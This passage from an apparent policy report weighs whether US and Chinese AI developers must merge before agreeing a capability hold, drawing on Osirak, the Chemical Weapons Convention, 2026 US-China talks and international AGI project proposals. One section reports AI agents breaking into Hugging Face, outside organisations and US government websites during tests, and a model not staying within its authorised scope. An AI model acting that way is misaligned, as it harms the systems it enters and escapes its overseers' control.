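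The main difference today is how much the follower expects to lose. In 1964 the United States, which was considering an attack on China, was much stronger and would remain so. In the AI race, China could be the weaker side and could fear losing power permanently. However, both countries now have large nuclear arsenals, so an attack would expose the attacker to far worse retaliation than the United States faced from China in 1964.

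### Israel's strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. The target was a single large building, and Iraq could do little to retaliate because it was already at war with Iran. The Israeli government also believed that time was short because, as Prime Minister Menachem Begin explained, striking the reactor after it began operating could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

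In the inequality, p was high, c was low, and Israel expected c to rise soon. A half-finished national AI project could likewise give a rival a concentrated target and limited time to attack it, although the rival would face much stronger retaliation than Israel did.

Historians and officials still disagree about what the strike achieved. Its defenders argue that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Its critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and that French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt to use it that way.

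In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the attack pushed Iraq towards a slower and more difficult way of making bomb material, but also set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. A decade later, despite serious inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

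An attack on American AI companies could have a similar result. The government might respond by taking over the surviving developers, hiding their work and giving them far more money, which would create the project the attacker feared. Iraq took about ten years to recover, longer than the eight years that made an attack worthwhile in the earlier example. The United States has far more money and engineers than Iraq had, so it could probably replace its datacentres much sooner.

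## Whether two governments could agree without merging their developers

Governments often sign treaties that bind industries they do not own. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the United States promised to cut production and then divided the permitted amount among DuPont and its competitors. The companies stayed separate, and other countries dealt only with the US government. If a capability hold could work the same way, neither the United States nor China would have to merge its AI developers first.

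### How the Chemical Weapons Convention covers private companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the most thorough example. Its 193 members may not make or keep chemical weapons, but their industries use many of the same ingredients. Ink makers use thiodiglycol, which a weapons maker can turn into mustard gas. Plastics makers use phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War.

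Each government must pass laws that apply the ban to everyone on its territory, with criminal penalties. It must also name a national authority to deal with the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In the United States this is the State Department, while the Commerce Department collects reports from companies. The amount a plant can make before it has to report depends on how dangerous the chemical is:

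| Group | Example | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no peaceful use | Sarin | Tiny amounts, from about 100 grams |
| Some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Large-scale commercial use | Phosgene | 30 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes |

The government passes the declarations to the OPCW, whose inspectors check them by visiting a selection of plants. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, they made about 240 such visits a year. Companies can protect trade secrets by negotiating what inspectors see, for instance by covering equipment unrelated to the declared chemical.

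By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The most serious known violations came from governments, not chemical companies. Syria joined in 2013, and in 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stockpile, but in March 2018 two men whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers tried to kill a former spy in England with a nerve agent. These cases are some evidence against the idea that a state-run AI developer would keep an agreement better than private ones, though the comparison is limited because chemical companies had little to gain by cheating.

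### Which parts carry over to AI

A national authority would carry over easily to an agreement without mergers. Even the modest US-China incident channel described below seems to need something similar. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge says both governments would have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, then agree on which ones to share. China already requires companies to register public chatbots and assess their security, though these rules cover what a company releases, not what it trains.

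Declarations like those required by the Chemical Weapons Convention would work for datacentres and large training runs, which are large enough to be counted. Inspection would work less well, because a chemist can test a sample for sarin but no equivalent test exists for a new training method. The rules would also need to change much faster. Members first amended the convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals in 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect, whereas an AI agreement would be useless within a year or two if its rules stayed the same.

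The biggest difference from the Chemical Weapons Convention is what the industry would give up. The main American chemical trade association helped shape the convention and lobbied the Senate to ratify it in 1997. Its members did not sell nerve agents, and they stood to lose export sales if the United States stayed out. Under a hold, AI developers would have to give up their next product, so they would have far more reason to fight it.

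A government can weaken a treaty while joining it, as the United States did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 1998 act that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Congress would probably want similar exceptions in an AI agreement, since AI secrets are worth more than the chemical industry's.

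### What a law adds to the arithmetic

In the earlier twelve-company example, a company that cheated lost only its share of the future benefits. A government can add fines, prison sentences and the loss of the company's chips. Let f be the expected penalty as a fraction of the prize V, so that cheating is worth V(1 − f). Holding is then at least as good when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/(n(1 − f)).

For twelve companies, the threshold falls as the penalty rises:

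| Expected penalty, as a share of the prize | Discount factor each company needs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92 |
| One half | 0.83 |
| Three quarters | 0.67 |
| Five sixths | 0.50 |
| Eleven twelfths or more | 0 |

If companies face an expected penalty for cheating equal to five sixths of the prize, an agreement among twelve of them is as easy to maintain as one between two states that face no penalty. The expected penalty is the actual penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if half of all cheaters escape, the actual penalty has to be about 1.7 times the prize. Few fines are that large, but a government can also close a company or jail its managers.

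A merger removes the companies' separate interests, while a law leaves those interests in place and outweighs them with penalties. Either way, the two governments still have to trust each other, since neither can fine the other. Both methods also fail if a government does not want to enforce the hold, or if a company gains a capability so decisive that the government can no longer punish it.

### The talks from May to September 2026

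American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the South China Morning Post (2026) reported afterwards that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said Trump and Xi Jinping had held "constructive exchanges" on the subject.

Two months later, the governments had still announced few details (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, who wanted talks because they would show Washington how China was progressing and where it was vulnerable. A government can hold talks for that reason without any interest in restraint. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that many Chinese commentators were also suspicious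 and thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared it was losing the race.

US and Chinese officials discussed AI again during trade talks on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. The lead negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, are economic officials, not arms control specialists.

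The White House published the results of the summit late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries would create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. They would also create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general. The Express Tribune reported that China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

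Neither government said which incidents would count. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He seems to have meant that he opposed new limits, and he claimed China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said people must always keep AI under control. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought these limited results might be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow.

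### The chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on AI chips. It tightened scrutiny of exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers, which they had been renting in datacentres abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, was therefore leading the talks on AI risk while his department helped restrict China's computing power.

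China objected, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The two leaders still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. According to the Chinese account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that the Chinese statement also promised more cooperation on AI, and that Washington had not yet published its own account.

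American officials described the results in interviews and at a news conference. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said this would not affect the competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

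The military understanding did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It resembles Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it covers much more. Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

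Trump went further on the same day, saying that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". This was a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

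| Meeting | What the two sides agreed on AI | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold a government dialogue | None |
| Washington, September | To continue the dialogue by November and set up an incident channel | None |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military actions (unwritten), and "joint guardrails" still to be defined | None |

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, their fourth meeting since May, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says Putin unlikely to attend Florida G20*. The known unfinished business is on trade, where the two sides have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods and decide what to do about a truce that expires on 10 January. The guardrails could come up too, but neither government has published a proposal, and it is unclear whether officials held the working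 session on AI that the White House had promised by November.

### What the talks say about merging

The two governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel while each country had several competing frontier developers. None of the officials or analysts quoted in these accounts named the number of companies as an obstacle. So the claim that the governments cannot deal with each other until they consolidate their developers looks wrong, at least for agreements of this kind.

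But these agreements require little of the companies. Reporting an incident may embarrass a company, but having to stop training means losing its next product. The talks are therefore weak evidence that two governments could make a dozen companies obey a hold. They are better evidence about what the governments want, since either could at least have proposed a hold, and neither did.

Merging each country's developers would leave both governments with their reasons to keep racing. Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan suggests that the United States wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. A hold with a common ceiling would conflict with that aim because it would let China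 catch up. In September, China rejected calls for a slowdown while it was still behind. McGuire says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### How large a lead is enough

Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives the best-known American argument about the US lead in AI. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate. But if democracies slow down on their own by more than the American lead, he writes, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible, to provide "breathing room".

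Suppose the United States and China are developing AI at the same pace, with the United States six months ahead. If the United States slows to a fraction r of that pace while China continues at a fraction s of it, China catches up after 6/(s − r) months, or never if s is no larger than r.

| American pace | China draws level if it does not slow down | China draws level if it goes at half pace |
|---|---|---|
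| Stopped | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half | 12 months | Never |
| Three quarters | 24 months | Never |

In the middle column, the United States gains six months of delay in total, however it spreads them out. Halving the pace for a year postpones dangerous AI by the same amount as stopping for six months. Even a one-year lead would be too short for safety research that takes several years. If China slows down as well, the limit loosens or disappears. (The model leaves out distillation, which would make Chinese developers slow down somewhat when the Americans did.)

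Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, a research organisation, replied to Amodei in the newsletter ChinaTalk. When Qian visited Washington, several people said that tighter export controls would make the United States comfortable enough to slow down. Qian asked how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, but they always implied that a larger lead would be better.

Qian thinks the problem is mostly psychological. Chinese models have trailed American ones on general benchmarks throughout the past year, yet many Americans continue to describe China as catching up or about to win. They do so by pointing to advantages that matter little for frontier models:

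- **Talent.** People point to prominent researchers who returned to China. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies also pay about an eighth as much as the leading American ones.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but its developers are short of advanced chips and memory, and extra electricity cannot replace those.
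- **Data.** China's surveillance system collects a great deal, but raw data matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that initial training on large amounts of text took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 7% by late 2026.

Qian argues that if Americans keep finding new reasons to feel threatened, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

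Qian does not show that the present lead is large enough to slow down safely. China can be consistently behind but only by months, in which case Amodei's warning holds. Qian's point that the required lead has not been specified is harder to answer. A government that said in advance what lead it needed, and how it would measure it, could later be held to that standard, whereas one that only wants a larger lead can always postpone slowing down. Trying to widen the lead also hurts diplomacy. The chip rule became the main dispute before a meeting that was supposed to discuss AI safety.

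Neither Amodei nor Qian is arguing about the number of American companies. A merger that widened the American lead would give the United States more breathing room by Amodei's reasoning, but by Qian's, Washington would probably find a new reason to be afraid.

### How far American companies restrained themselves

Several American developers paused some of their work in 2026. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, wrote on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted cyber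 evaluations by outside parties.

The Associated Press reported that OpenAI stopped again in late September, pausing training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, and that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, planned for October, because in tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

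These pauses cost money and no government ordered them, so they are evidence that companies can sometimes stop despite competitive pressure. But each company acted after its own systems had misbehaved, and it decided what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI began releasing its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after it restarted the delayed training run. A hold would require every developer to stop at an agreed level even if nothing had gone wrong, and to stay stopped even if it wanted to continue.

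Companies also worry about their own leads. In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei makes the same argument about China, but among domestic rivals a law could solve the problem by stopping all of them at once.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came closer to a common rule. Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

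The auditors could become useful to a hold because they would learn how each company trains its models and where it keeps its chips, which a national authority would also need to know. For now, an auditor who finds a problem cannot make a company stop. The accord also sets no ceiling on capability and covers only the companies that signed. The chemical convention differs mainly in being backed by law, which requires companies to make declarations and penalizes them for lying.

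Congress could pass such a law without merging any companies. Some members want to go much further. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology. A president with that view could veto the law, and he would be just as unlikely to impose a hold on a national project he controlled.

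### One project shared between countries

Some proposals would avoid a race by sharing AI development across borders, so that rivals join the same project instead of being asked to stop. Three such proposals differ greatly in how they treat China.

| Proposal | China's part | What happens to existing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Joint US-China laboratory | Full partner from the start | Two leading companies merge across the border |
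| Intelsat for AGI | Not a founder, but invited to join | They work under contract to the project |
| Open global investment | May buy shares, perhaps up to 20% | They stay private, and may be one or several |

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose the closest partnership. They think neither country would accept a freeze, because AI promises enormous civilian benefits as well as weapons. But copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so the leader could end the race by sharing its best one. Each side might, however, share a weaker model and keep a better one secret. To prevent this, the two governments would create a laboratory so well funded and staffed that nobody else could match it, perhaps by combining OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both countries would adapt the same base model to their own needs and split the computing power for running it roughly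 equally.

The plan works only while the joint laboratory stays ahead. Google, Alibaba or a secret national programme could overtake it, so the two governments would still need to monitor everyone else's chips. An equal split of computing power is also far from current policy. The best AI chip Chinese companies can legally buy from Nvidia is its second-tier model, and Washington has just made it harder for them to rent better ones. Two governments that trusted each other enough to share the world's best laboratory could probably also agree on a hold.

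Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, asks for much less. He would leave AGI development to one or more companies and encourage people and governments around the world to buy their shares. Foreign governments, including strategic rivals, would then receive part of the profits and some votes. He hopes this would make them less willing to join a risky race. He wants the host government to promise not to nationalise the companies, because nationalisation would wipe out the foreign owners' stake.

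His model therefore conflicts directly with a state takeover, though in one version a single company buys its competitors. The host government could still halt the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards, so his model is compatible with a hold. It offers China only limited benefits. A 20% shareholder can share in the profits but cannot stop the American armed forces from using the company's models, and Washington could freeze the shares in a crisis.

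Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its design on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Members would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. The project would hire companies to build AGI and could slow down at dangerous moments because it would have no serious competitor. The note is tentative and, by its own description, closer to work in progress.

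Votes would be allocated according to investment, and the United States would hold 52%, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The other founders would together hold 15%, bringing the founders' total to 67%, just over the two thirds required. China could buy shares later, but even all 23% of the equity on sale to later members would not let it block a major decision. The design leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, and leaves China out because Washington would probably refuse to accept it as a founder.

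China would have to choose between joining a project its rival controls and staying outside. If it stayed outside and kept training frontier models, it would lose AI-related trade with the members. The Soviet Union faced a milder version of this choice in the 1960s, when the United States held a majority of the votes in Intelsat. It stayed out, and in 1971 it founded a competing satellite organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies.
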